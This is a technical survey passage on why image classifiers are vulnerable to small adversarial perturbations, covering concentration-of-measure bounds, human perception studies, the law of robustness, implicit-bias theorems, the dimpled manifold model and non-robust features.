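Theorems about spheres and cubes can't tell us how spread out photographs are. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assumed that a smooth function *g* turns *k* independent Gaussian numbers into an image, as image-generating networks do. If no class covers more than half of the images and *g* has Lipschitz constant *L*, then for any classifier the share of images within distance η of a different prediction is at least

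$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

A change of size 2*L* therefore alters the prediction for at least 83% of images. If *L* is 1 and the images are scaled so that their typical norm is √*k*, this change is 20% of the typical norm when *k* is 100 and 2% when *k* is 10,000. The researchers also proved that two accurate classifiers must share many of these harmful changes, which would help explain transfer.

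They estimated the limit for two datasets using a generator with *k* = 100. The table compares each limit with the size of the change that was enough to alter trained networks' predictions for a quarter of the images. All sizes are percentages of the typical image norm.

| Dataset and network | Limit for any classifier | Measured on the network |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, small network (LeNet) | 36% | 0.39% |
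| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 10% | 0.2% |

The limit for CIFAR-10 is 500 times the distance at which the ordinary network failed, so the theorem doesn't rule out a far more stable classifier. Fawzi and colleagues think the limit is loose for images, which may explain part of the gap.

Other researchers measured concentration without assuming a generator. They looked for a set that contains a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget of it. If a classifier's errors formed this set, its adversarial error would be as low as its test error permits. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reports a large gap between this optimum and the best trained models in most settings. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration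 Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the search by using regions with a single flat boundary. For CIFAR-10, they found a region that held about 5% of the images and had only about another 1% within a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. A classifier with a test error of 5% could therefore have an adversarial error of 6.3%, compared with 18.1% under the earlier method. For MNIST, with a test error of about 1% and a budget of 0.3, the adversarial error could be 1.75%.

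The distances lead to the same conclusion. Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space that contained 1% of MNIST digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For a convolutional network with a test error of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3.

These calculations ignore the labels, so the best arrangement of errors may be one that no sensible training method would produce. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, give an example with two clouds of points, one per class. Errors would reduce stability least on the far side of one cloud, where inputs are easiest to classify, but real classifiers tend to make them between the clouds, where more inputs are nearby. Zhang and Evans also estimated the limit on stability for CIFAR-10 when the errors must be images that human labellers disagree on about as much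 as the ones leading models get wrong. This limit was much stricter. They conclude that ambiguous images may explain more of the remaining fragility of adversarially trained models than concentration does.

Concentration is therefore a real obstacle for data that fill a high-dimensional space, but probably a minor one for these image datasets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, similarly says that the geometry of spheres alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples.

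### Are people stable?

People often cite human vision as proof that a stable classifier exists. If humans recognise almost every photograph and small changes never mislead them, no theorem that covers all classifiers can rule out stability on photographs. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that either small changes can fool humans too, or no smooth function of very many independent variables generates natural images.

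Small changes to an image can sway people in some conditions. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some of the images to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. The changes were 32 grey levels out of 255, which was enough to notice but not enough to change what a person would see with unlimited time.

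As a control, Elsayed and colleagues added the same pattern upside down, to test whether any disturbance of that strength would make people less accurate. In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, they altered a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. They report that adversarial changes that transferred well between networks also influenced people's choices. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found an influence on people.

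How much a change to an image affects people's answers depends heavily on the network used to find it. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that changes designed on ordinary networks barely affected people's answers, but those designed on adversarially trained networks, with a Euclidean norm of 30, led people to name a different category about 90% of the time. Spread evenly over a photograph with 150,000 values between 0 and 1, this is about 0.08 per value, or 20 grey levels. That is much larger than the changes that fool ordinary networks, and it may be large enough to alter what the picture shows.

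Some apparent agreement between people and networks comes from the design of the experiment. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people often seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

People are clearly more stable than ordinary networks against changes designed to fool those networks. But researchers can't compute a brain's gradients, so these experiments can't find the smallest change that would fool a person. Perfect stability also isn't always desirable. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) points out that a faint line drawing laid over a photograph can have a small norm and still mean something to a viewer. A classifier that ignored every change of that size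 would miss things that people see.

### The law of robustness

Even if a stable fit exists, a small network may be unable to represent it. A model with *n* adjustable parameters can typically fit *n* training examples. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that a smooth fit to noisy data needs about *d* times as many parameters, where *d* is the dimension of the input.

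Let the recorded values *y* lie between −1 and 1, and let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of *y* among identical inputs. If a model with *p* parameters has an average squared training error of at most σ² − γ, for some γ above zero, then with high probability

$$\text{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \text{constant} \times \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here Lip(*f*) is the model's Lipschitz constant. A model that interpolates always meets the condition when there is noise, since its training error is zero.

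The theorem needs three main assumptions:

- The data contain noise. Without it, the correct function might itself be smooth and simple, and a small model could fit it.
- The parameters aren't astronomically large, and small changes in them cause only limited changes in the model's output.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This is a form of concentration in which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian data and data spread evenly over a sphere or cube have this property, with inputs scaled so that typical distances stay around 1 as *d* grows.

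The proof compares the number of functions a model can represent with the chance that a given one fits the data. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant *L*. To fit, it must be near +1 on about half of the training points and near −1 on the rest. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function is close to its average on most inputs, so at least one of these values is rare. Ignoring constants, the function takes the rare value on a random input with probability at most e^(−*d*/*L*²). About half of the *n* training inputs would have to land in that region, and the chance of this is roughly e^(−*nd*/*L*²).

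A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that at least one of them fits is therefore at most about e^(*p* − *nd*/*L*²), which is close to zero unless *L* is at least about √(*nd*/*p*). Distilling a large network into a small one doesn't avoid this limit, because the small network still has few parameters.

For data spread over a sphere, Bubeck and Sellke also describe a model that reaches the limit. It places a smooth bump at each training point, whose height equals the recorded value. The points are usually more than 1 apart, so the bumps can slope gently without interfering with each other. Each bump takes *d* numbers for its position and one for its height, so the model has *n*(*d* + 1) parameters. It fits any labels exactly, including wrong ones, and its Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with *n*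 or *d*.

On MNIST, *nd* is 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million. For a network with 200,000 parameters, √(*nd*/*p*) is 15.3, and for one with 3 million it is 4.0. If a model outputs exactly +1 or −1 at a training point, a Lipschitz constant of 15.3 guarantees the sign of its prediction only within a distance of 0.065 of that point, and a constant of 4.0 guarantees it within 0.25, on a scale where typical inputs have a norm of about 1. These figures leave out the theorem's constants and logarithmic factors, so they mainly show the effect of size. With 15 times as many parameters, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant is about a quarter as large.

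Real digits vary in far fewer than 784 directions. With an effective dimension of 15, the two figures drop to 2.1 and 0.55. Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and estimate that a smooth fit to MNIST needs between one and ten million parameters. They compare this with earlier experiments on adversarial training. In those experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. They call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images in the maximum norm, whereas the theorem is about training error and Euclidean distance. The noise level of MNIST is also unclear. In 2021, they used the same reasoning to estimate that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest robustly trained networks at the time had about a billion.

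The law gives only a necessary condition, so having enough parameters doesn't guarantee that a model is stable. In the wave model of Narang and colleagues, which had far more parameters than training points, the weighting of the waves determined whether the fit was fragile. Shalizi's objection to the AlexNet bounds also applies here, because a large Lipschitz constant may come from a steep slope far from any real input.

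### Later versions of the law

Isoperimetry is a strong assumption, and much later work tries to weaken it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that for general data about *n* parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, instead of *nd*. For inputs known only to lie in a bounded region, the proven minimum for the Lipschitz constant is of order *n*^(1/*d*), according to the survey in *Does Order Matter* (2026). For 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, that is 1.01, which is no real restriction. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original √(*nd*/*p*) bound for data that concentrate less tightly than Gaussian data, if the model class also meets a complexity condition.

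The assumption about parameter size is needed only for some networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for networks with one hidden layer of standard piecewise-linear units and weights of any size. In such networks, a smooth fit needs on the order of one hidden unit per training example. Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks with one more layer and enormous weights that break the law.

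*The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers, whose output jumps between labels and so has no useful slope. If a classifier has a low training error but fewer than about *nd* parameters, either its score has a large Lipschitz constant or its predictions are typically close to changing.

Stability around the training points alone can require far fewer parameters. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, can fit any *n* distinct examples with only about √*n* parameters, or roughly 245 for 60,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) examines how many parameters such a network needs if its predictions must also stay the same within a given radius of every training example. The number depends on the ratio of that radius to the distance between examples with different labels. When the ratio is small, the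 stable fit needs no more parameters than an ordinary one, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and the number grows as the ratio rises. This doesn't contradict the law of robustness, because a network can be constant close to each training example and very steep elsewhere.

### Finding and checking a stable model

Even if a stable model exists and needs only a reasonable number of parameters, finding it may take too much computation. Pal and colleagues stress that their proof gives no general method for constructing a stable classifier. They note that it is compatible with earlier results showing that finding one is computationally hard for some learning problems. Those problems were specially constructed, and it is unclear whether finding a stable classifier for photographs is similarly hard.

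Checking a model's stability is also difficult. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that a network's accuracy under attack is hard to approximate well and NP-hard to compute exactly, which means that no known method is fast for every network. A network of ReLU units is linear within each region where the same units are switched on, but the number of regions can be enormous, and gradient searches explore only a few of them.

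One way to avoid this is to build networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The gap between the top two scores then guarantees a stable distance without any search. The true distance may be larger, and training such a network to be accurate on new images is a separate problem.

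## Why does ordinary training find fragile solutions when stable ones exist?

A stable rule can fit every label in standard image datasets, yet ordinary training produces networks that misclassify slightly altered versions of nearly every image. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent until the network reaches one of many exact fits to the data. Researchers have proved that either the random start or the gradient descent can cause fragility, though only for simplified networks or data.

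### Networks that have learned nothing

A linear classifier with random starting weights of size about 1/√*d* has a weight norm close to 1. If an input has *d* values of typical size 1, their contributions to the score largely cancel, so the score is usually around 1 or less. The input's distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the weight norm, so it is also usually around 1 or less. A photograph with 150,000 such values has a norm of about 387, so a change of size 1 is about 0.26% of its norm.

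Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved nearly the same result for deep ReLU networks with random weights, if each layer is much narrower than the one before. For an input of norm √*d*, the output is at most about √(ln *d*), while the slope stays above a constant everywhere near the input. Moving the input along the slope by a distance of order √(ln *d*) therefore changes the sign of the output. The theorem holds for any input, whereas the limits based on concentration of measure require data spread out in a particular way.

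They also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, using MNIST images scaled to a norm of 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example only a few units away.

Later proofs dropped the condition that layers must shrink. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole input. If negating each layer's input negates its output, only the first layer has to be random. Such a network gives *x* and −*x* opposite answers, so exactly half of all rotated versions of an input get each answer. In high dimensions, almost every rotated version lies close to one with the opposite answer. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so the original input very likely does too.

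This proof doesn't show how to find the harmful change. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) showed that a single gradient step finds one with at least 95% probability, at a distance of about 1/√*d* of the input's norm, where *d* is the number of values in the input. Their theorem covers networks of fixed depth with smooth units, which excludes ReLU. Both convolutional results require a fairly large number of values at each position of the input. A colour photograph has only three, so the theorems don't directly cover ordinary image networks.

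A network with random weights has not been trained on any data, so its label can change between nearby inputs without memorisation. However, these theorems concern instability rather than adversarial examples in the full sense, because a random network classifies an input correctly only by chance. Training could also remove the instability, so explaining why trained networks are fragile requires an argument about training itself.

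### A preference for small parameters

Gradient descent favours some exact fits over others even when nothing in the loss asks for it, a tendency called implicit bias. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes labelled +1 and −1, an earlier theorem describes where this bias leads. Doubling every parameter multiplies the network's scores by four without changing any prediction. Once the network gets every training label right, it can therefore keep lowering the usual losses by making its parameters larger. The parameters grow without limit, but their proportions settle down to a candidate solution of

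$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i$$

where θ is the list of all parameters. Training is thus drawn towards small parameters that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. (The limit meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, but it need not be the minimum.)

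In a linear classifier, small weights keep the boundary far from the training examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, use a small example to show that a hidden layer can reverse this. Suppose there are 10,000 training inputs with 10,000 values each. Input *i* has the value 100 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere, and half of the inputs belong to each class. Two networks both have one hidden unit per position, and both give every training input a score of exactly +1 or −1:

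- In the network with thresholds, a unit responds only when the value in its position is above 50. No change smaller than 50 can alter the prediction for a training input.
- In the network without thresholds, a unit responds to any positive value, in proportion to its size. Adding 0.04 in each of the 5,000 positions that belong to the other class moves the score from 1 to −1. The Euclidean norm of this change is only 0.04 × √5,000 = 2.8.

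The squared parameters add up to about 20,000 with thresholds and 10,000 without them, so a preference for small parameters favours the fragile network.

Vardi and his co-authors then proved that training leads to fragile networks whenever the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other and not too numerous. If both classes are well represented among *m* examples, a single perturbation of size about √(*d*/*m*), added for one class and subtracted for the other, changes the prediction on every training example. This holds for any number of hidden units. By the law of robustness, a smooth fit needs many parameters, but in this setting having them doesn't lead training to a stable fit.

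The theorem allows only about √*d* examples when the inputs are random, but in experiments the effect persisted with up to *d*^1.5 examples. At least 92% of the training examples had scores close to the minimum, and one change much smaller than √*d* altered the predictions for all of them. Networks with 100 and 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile. These networks were trained on random labels, and for much longer than usual, until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰.

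### One change that fools the network almost everywhere

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the argument to fresh inputs and much larger training sets. The data form *k* clusters whose centres have norm √*d* and are nearly perpendicular, and every point in a cluster has the same label. Once the training set is large enough to include every cluster, a fully trained network with one hidden layer and any number of units has almost no test error but is fragile.

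Suppose that *d* is 10,000 and there are 400 clusters, half in each class. The centres have norm 100 and are exactly perpendicular, so any two are 141 apart, and every input lies very close to its centre. About 34,000 training examples are enough for the theorem. A simple linear classifier for these data gives an input *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\, \mu_j \cdot x$$

where μⱼ is the centre of cluster *j* and *y*ⱼ is its label. An input at a "plus" centre scores 1, because the other 399 centres are perpendicular to it and contribute nothing.

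Suppose we subtract 1/400 of every "plus" centre from the input and add 1/400 of every "minus" centre. Each of the 400 terms in the score falls by 1/400, so the score drops to zero, and any larger step in the same direction changes the prediction. Because the 400 shifts are perpendicular, their combined norm is only 100 × √400/400 = 5. The same change works on every "plus" input, and the reverse change works on every "minus" input.

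A stable network for these data needs just 400 hidden units, one per cluster, with thresholds that keep each unit off for inputs from other clusters. Changing the prediction at a centre then takes a step of about 50. Frei and colleagues proved that training instead finds a network that resembles the linear classifier, in that moving an input towards any cluster centre affects the network's score. A change of order √(*d*/*k*), built from the centres in the same way, is enough to make the trained network misclassify almost all fresh inputs.

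Since this change depends only on the cluster centres, it also works on networks trained on other samples of the same data. This could explain some of the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues found between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. The fragility also does not depend on memorisation, because the change exploits what the network has learned about all the clusters and works whether or not a given input was in the training set.

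If there are only a few clusters, √(*d*/*k*) is about as large as the distance between clusters, and the theorem doesn't establish fragility. The proof also assumes infinitely small training steps and unlimited training time, and it doesn't cover deeper networks.

### Directions in which the data don't vary

A network can also be fragile because some of its weights never change in training. Each training step adds a combination of training inputs to a first-layer unit's weights. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, as the corner pixels of MNIST digits are, the weights attached to it keep their random starting values. Brightening that pixel can then change the predicted label.

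Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a general version of this for data that lie in a flat subspace of the input space. Let ℓ be the number of dimensions perpendicular to the data, and let *a* be the share of hidden units that are active at a given input. If only the first layer trains, the slope of the score in the perpendicular directions is, with high probability, at least

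$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,\ell}{2d}}$$

If half of the units are active and the data occupy very few of the dimensions, the slope is about 0.5. At that slope, a score of 5 would fall to zero within a distance of 10, which is small compared with the norm of 387 for a photograph with 150,000 values of typical size 1.

A steep slope doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the slope may change as the input changes. Melamed and her co-authors therefore proved that a small perpendicular change alters the prediction, and that its direction is the same for every input. This proof requires ℓ to be much larger than the number of hidden units, so for MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, it covers networks with at most three hidden units. The researchers describe the requirement on ℓ as a limitation of their method.

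If the theory is right, smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights should make networks more stable. With a penalty of λ and a step size of *s*, the untrained part of the weights shrinks by a factor of 1 − *s*λ at each step. If *s* is 0.1 and λ is 0.0005, both common values for image networks, less than 2% of it remains after 80,000 steps. Networks trained with such penalties are still easy to fool, so leftover starting weights can't be the full explanation.

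Real images also don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. About 90% of the variance lies in 86 directions for MNIST and 98 for CIFAR-10. The other directions have a little variance, so the weights along them still train, but slowly. Melamed and colleagues leave data on curved surfaces as an open problem.

These untrained weights are one cause of the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin described. They measured tilt as the angle between a linear classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. They argued that some tilt improves accuracy and blamed the harmful excess on overfitting. In Melamed and colleagues' setting, however, harmful tilt can appear with any amount of data, because more data from the same subspace never change the weights perpendicular to it.

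### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a similar explanation for data on a curved surface. Natural images occupy a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. This surface is like a sheet of paper lying flat in the middle of a room, with images of cats and guacamole scattered across it. In the dimpled manifold model, the decision boundary is a second sheet almost touching the first, dipping just below the cats and rising just above the guacamole, rather than a set of vertical walls between the two kinds. A tiny downward step therefore changes a cat's label to guacamole without bringing the image any closer to a real image of guacamole.

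In the model, training first moves the boundary close to the image surface, then slowly forms shallow dimples around the training images. Steep slopes perpendicular to the surface make this easier because the boundary has to bend less to classify every image correctly, but they also put adversarial examples very close to the images.

Shamir and colleagues saw both phases in small networks trained on two- and three-dimensional inputs. For a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. They also approximated the image surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Attacks perpendicular to this surface needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted attacks. Attacks along the surface needed much larger changes, which had a visible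 meaning, such as reshaping an aeroplane's wings to look like a bird's.

These attack sizes are weaker evidence for the model than they seem. Suppose the surface has 100 dimensions out of 3,072 and the network's gradient points in a random direction relative to it. If the boundary is flat, an attack perpendicular to the surface would need a change only about 2% larger than an unrestricted attack, while an attack along the surface would need one about 5.5 times as large. This gap would arise simply because most directions are perpendicular to the surface, so only a clearly larger gap would support the model.

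The first phase may also explain less than the model suggests. The boundary was already close to the CIFAR-10 images before training, as we would expect from the theorems on random networks. Leaving the data surface also can't account for every adversarial example, since Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the sphere that their inputs came from. Shamir and colleagues themselves list transfer as the main unsolved problem.

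The 2023 theorem supports part of the dimpled manifold model, but in the theorem the steep slopes are left over from the random starting weights, whereas in the model they develop during training because they make fitting easier.

### Compressed features and hidden layers

Another explanation is that networks base their decisions on too little of the input. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) and *Trust but Verify* (2019) both argue that a classifier that compresses its input into a few features is necessarily fragile. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the smallest change that fools a network can be only 1/√*d* of the smallest change that fools the best possible classifier. They report that their experiments, including some on ImageNet networks,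 closely match the theory.

A simple case shows how such a ratio can arise. Suppose one class is a single image with *d* = 10,000 pixels, each +1 or −1, and the other class is its negative. A classifier that compares the whole input with both images withstands any change with a norm below 100, but one that uses only a single pixel fails if that pixel changes by just over 1 in the wrong direction, which is about 1/√*d* as large.

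But compression alone doesn't make a classifier fragile. The stable classifier in this example can also reduce the input to a single number, its overall similarity to one of the two images. Stability depends on whether the features that the network keeps include most of the difference between the classes. The title's phrase "root cause" is therefore too strong unless something also explains why training keeps the wrong features. Salvatore and colleagues' measurements fit the compression account, because a network whose classes vary in nearly every direction uses very little of each image.

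*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the fragility to the way ordinary training arranges examples inside the hidden layers. Its method trains one layer at a time, then freezes it. Each layer's loss combines a classification loss with a penalty that holds the ratio of distances between classes to distances within classes at a chosen value. On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, networks with three hidden layers trained this way reached about the same accuracy as under ordinary training and lost less accuracy under attack.

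This suggests that the training method matters even when the architecture and accuracy stay the same. But the main comparison uses the fast gradient sign method, which can miss nearby errors. The accompanying theory models the new training method with a single hidden layer and doesn't prove that ordinary training must produce fragile networks.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

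| Explanation | Evidence | Direction of the harmful change | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Theorems for untrained networks | Along the network's gradient | No prediction for trained networks |
| Preference for small parameters | Theorems for one hidden layer and nearly perpendicular inputs or clusters | A mixture of all the training inputs or cluster centres | A different preference among exact fits |
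| Untrained weights | Theorems for one hidden layer and data in a flat subspace | Perpendicular to the data, the same for every input | Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights |
| Dimpled manifold | Experiments | Perpendicular to the image surface near each input | Limiting the slopes, at some cost in accuracy |
| Feature compression | Theorem and experiments | Along the features that the network keeps | Using more of the difference between the classes |
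| Hidden-layer geometry | Experiments and a model of the new training method | No specific direction | Controlling the distances between and within classes in each layer |

The two sets of theorems about trained networks have different implications for penalizing large weights. In the cluster example, a preference for small parameters leads to the fragile network, so the penalty should not be expected to help. For data in a flat subspace, the penalty removes the leftover weights and makes the network more stable. Both results can hold for the same network, because the cluster centres lie in the subspace containing the data and the leftover weights lie outside it.

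Melamed and colleagues tested the two kinds of direction separately on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Starting the first layer with smaller weights moved the boundary further away in the perpendicular directions, and unrestricted attacks also needed larger changes. The distance to the boundary within the 32 dimensions hardly changed, so any fragility there must have another cause, such as the preference for small parameters or the patterns the network has learned from the data.

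## Do adversarial changes exploit real patterns in the data or the way networks store them?

A network could be fragile because of the patterns it learns from its data. These patterns may be so faint that a small change to the image reverses them. The network may also store so many patterns in so few dimensions that changing one disturbs the others.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

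Training a network only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over other patterns that predict "dog". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and their co-authors argued that image datasets contain many patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. Networks learn to use these patterns, and adversarial changes reverse them.

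They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, they measure how well a feature predicts the label before and after the worst change within the budget:

$$\text{usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big], \qquad \text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+r)\Big]$$

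A non-robust feature here has a usefulness clearly above zero but a robust usefulness below zero. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

Suppose each input consists of two independent measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Either measurement alone identifies the class 84% of the time, and each has a usefulness of 0.71. An attacker who can change a measurement by up to 0.2 can lower the first's usefulness only to 0.57, but the second's to −0.71.

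The most accurate classifier adds the first measurement to 10 times the second, which is fainter but just as informative. It is right 92% of the time, but only 50% of the time under attack. A classifier that ignores the second measurement is right 84% of the time, and 79% under attack. The more accurate classifier fits the data correctly, but it is fragile because it relies on the faint measurement.

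### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether adversarial changes carry real information about the classes, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all appear mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class. The largest change allowed had a Euclidean norm of 0.5, or about two grey levels per value if spread evenly.
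3. They labelled the altered image with the target class. A person would see a normal picture of a cat with the label "deer".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone, then tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

If the changes exploited only quirks of the original network, the new network would learn to detect those quirks, which would not help it classify ordinary photographs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 should then be about 10%, the same as guessing. The table gives the actual accuracies, including those for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

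| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class and labelled as that class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class in the list and labelled as that class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, although its accuracies are lower. With random targets, the attack can make visible features slightly predictive of the assigned labels. For example, if a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, random labelling removes its link to the label, but an attack that shifts it by 0.1 towards the assigned class restores a weak link that a network could learn. When the target is always the next class, every training cat is labelled "deer", so a network that relied on visible shapes would label every test cat a deer, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore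 come from the faint patterns, which the new network learned even though visible shapes also predicted its training labels.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% when the target was the next class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same design to medical images, where the altered images look mislabelled even to a specialist.

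In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace objected that the new network might be copying the old one, whose predictions supplied all the labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying the old one's weights. It could be copying the features the old network uses, but this would help on ordinary images only if those features were useful there, which is what the experiment was meant to show.

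### Taking the faint patterns out

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a training set without non-robust features. They first adversarially trained a network so that it relied mostly on robust features. Then, for each training image, they picked another image at random and altered it until the network's last hidden layer responded to both images in almost the same way. They gave the altered image the training image's label. Because the starting image was chosen at random, any feature that the network ignored should no longer predict the label.

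They then trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they used an ordinary network to build a second dataset in the same way. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images for different limits on the Euclidean size of the adversarial change.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
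| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images built from the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images built from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the changed data produced a partly stable network, so the training method and architecture can't be the whole cause of the fragility.

Later tests weakened this result. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked similar networks with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, which reduced accuracy to about 12% at a maximum-norm budget of 4/255. In Crawford and colleagues' version, the new network's accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used to build the images. They found that most successful attacks on the new network still exploited non-robust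 features. They argue that strong, visible features are partly made of faint ones, and that a network can learn to recognise the rebuilt images by the faint parts alone, so changing the dataset doesn't force it to use the visible pattern as a whole.

### Shared patterns as an explanation of transfer

Non-robust features would explain why adversarial examples transfer, even between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Any pattern that predicts the label in one half also predicts it in the other. If both networks learn it, a change that reverses it will mislead both. The networks should also tend to make the same mistake, because the altered image contains the faint pattern of a particular wrong class.

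Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained a network of each architecture on the images altered towards the next class, and measured how often the original network's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of the same architecture. In architectures that learned more from the altered images, the ordinary network was fooled more often. Five is a small sample, but we should expect this result if transfer depends on learning the same faint patterns.

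### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that other adversarial examples carry no such information. In an ordinary attack, the attacker looks for a change that makes one network choose the target class. Nakkiran also required ten other networks trained on the same data to keep giving the correct answer, so the search had to find weaknesses that only the attacked network has.

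Nakkiran used both kinds of attack to alter CIFAR-10 images towards the next class, then trained a new network on each set of altered images. The changes were limited to 8/255 in the maximum norm and 2.5 in the Euclidean norm.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a fresh network | Accuracy after training on the altered images | Test images given the next class's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
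| Ordinary, maximum norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Restricted, maximum norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean norm | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Restricted, Euclidean norm | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The restricted attack fooled its target as reliably as the ordinary attack, but its adversarial examples hardly transferred to other networks. A network trained on them learned to give the visible shapes the wrong labels, and classified most cats as deer. This also answers Wallace's objection, because the restricted images match the attacked network's predictions almost as well as the ordinary ones do, yet the new network learned nothing useful from them.

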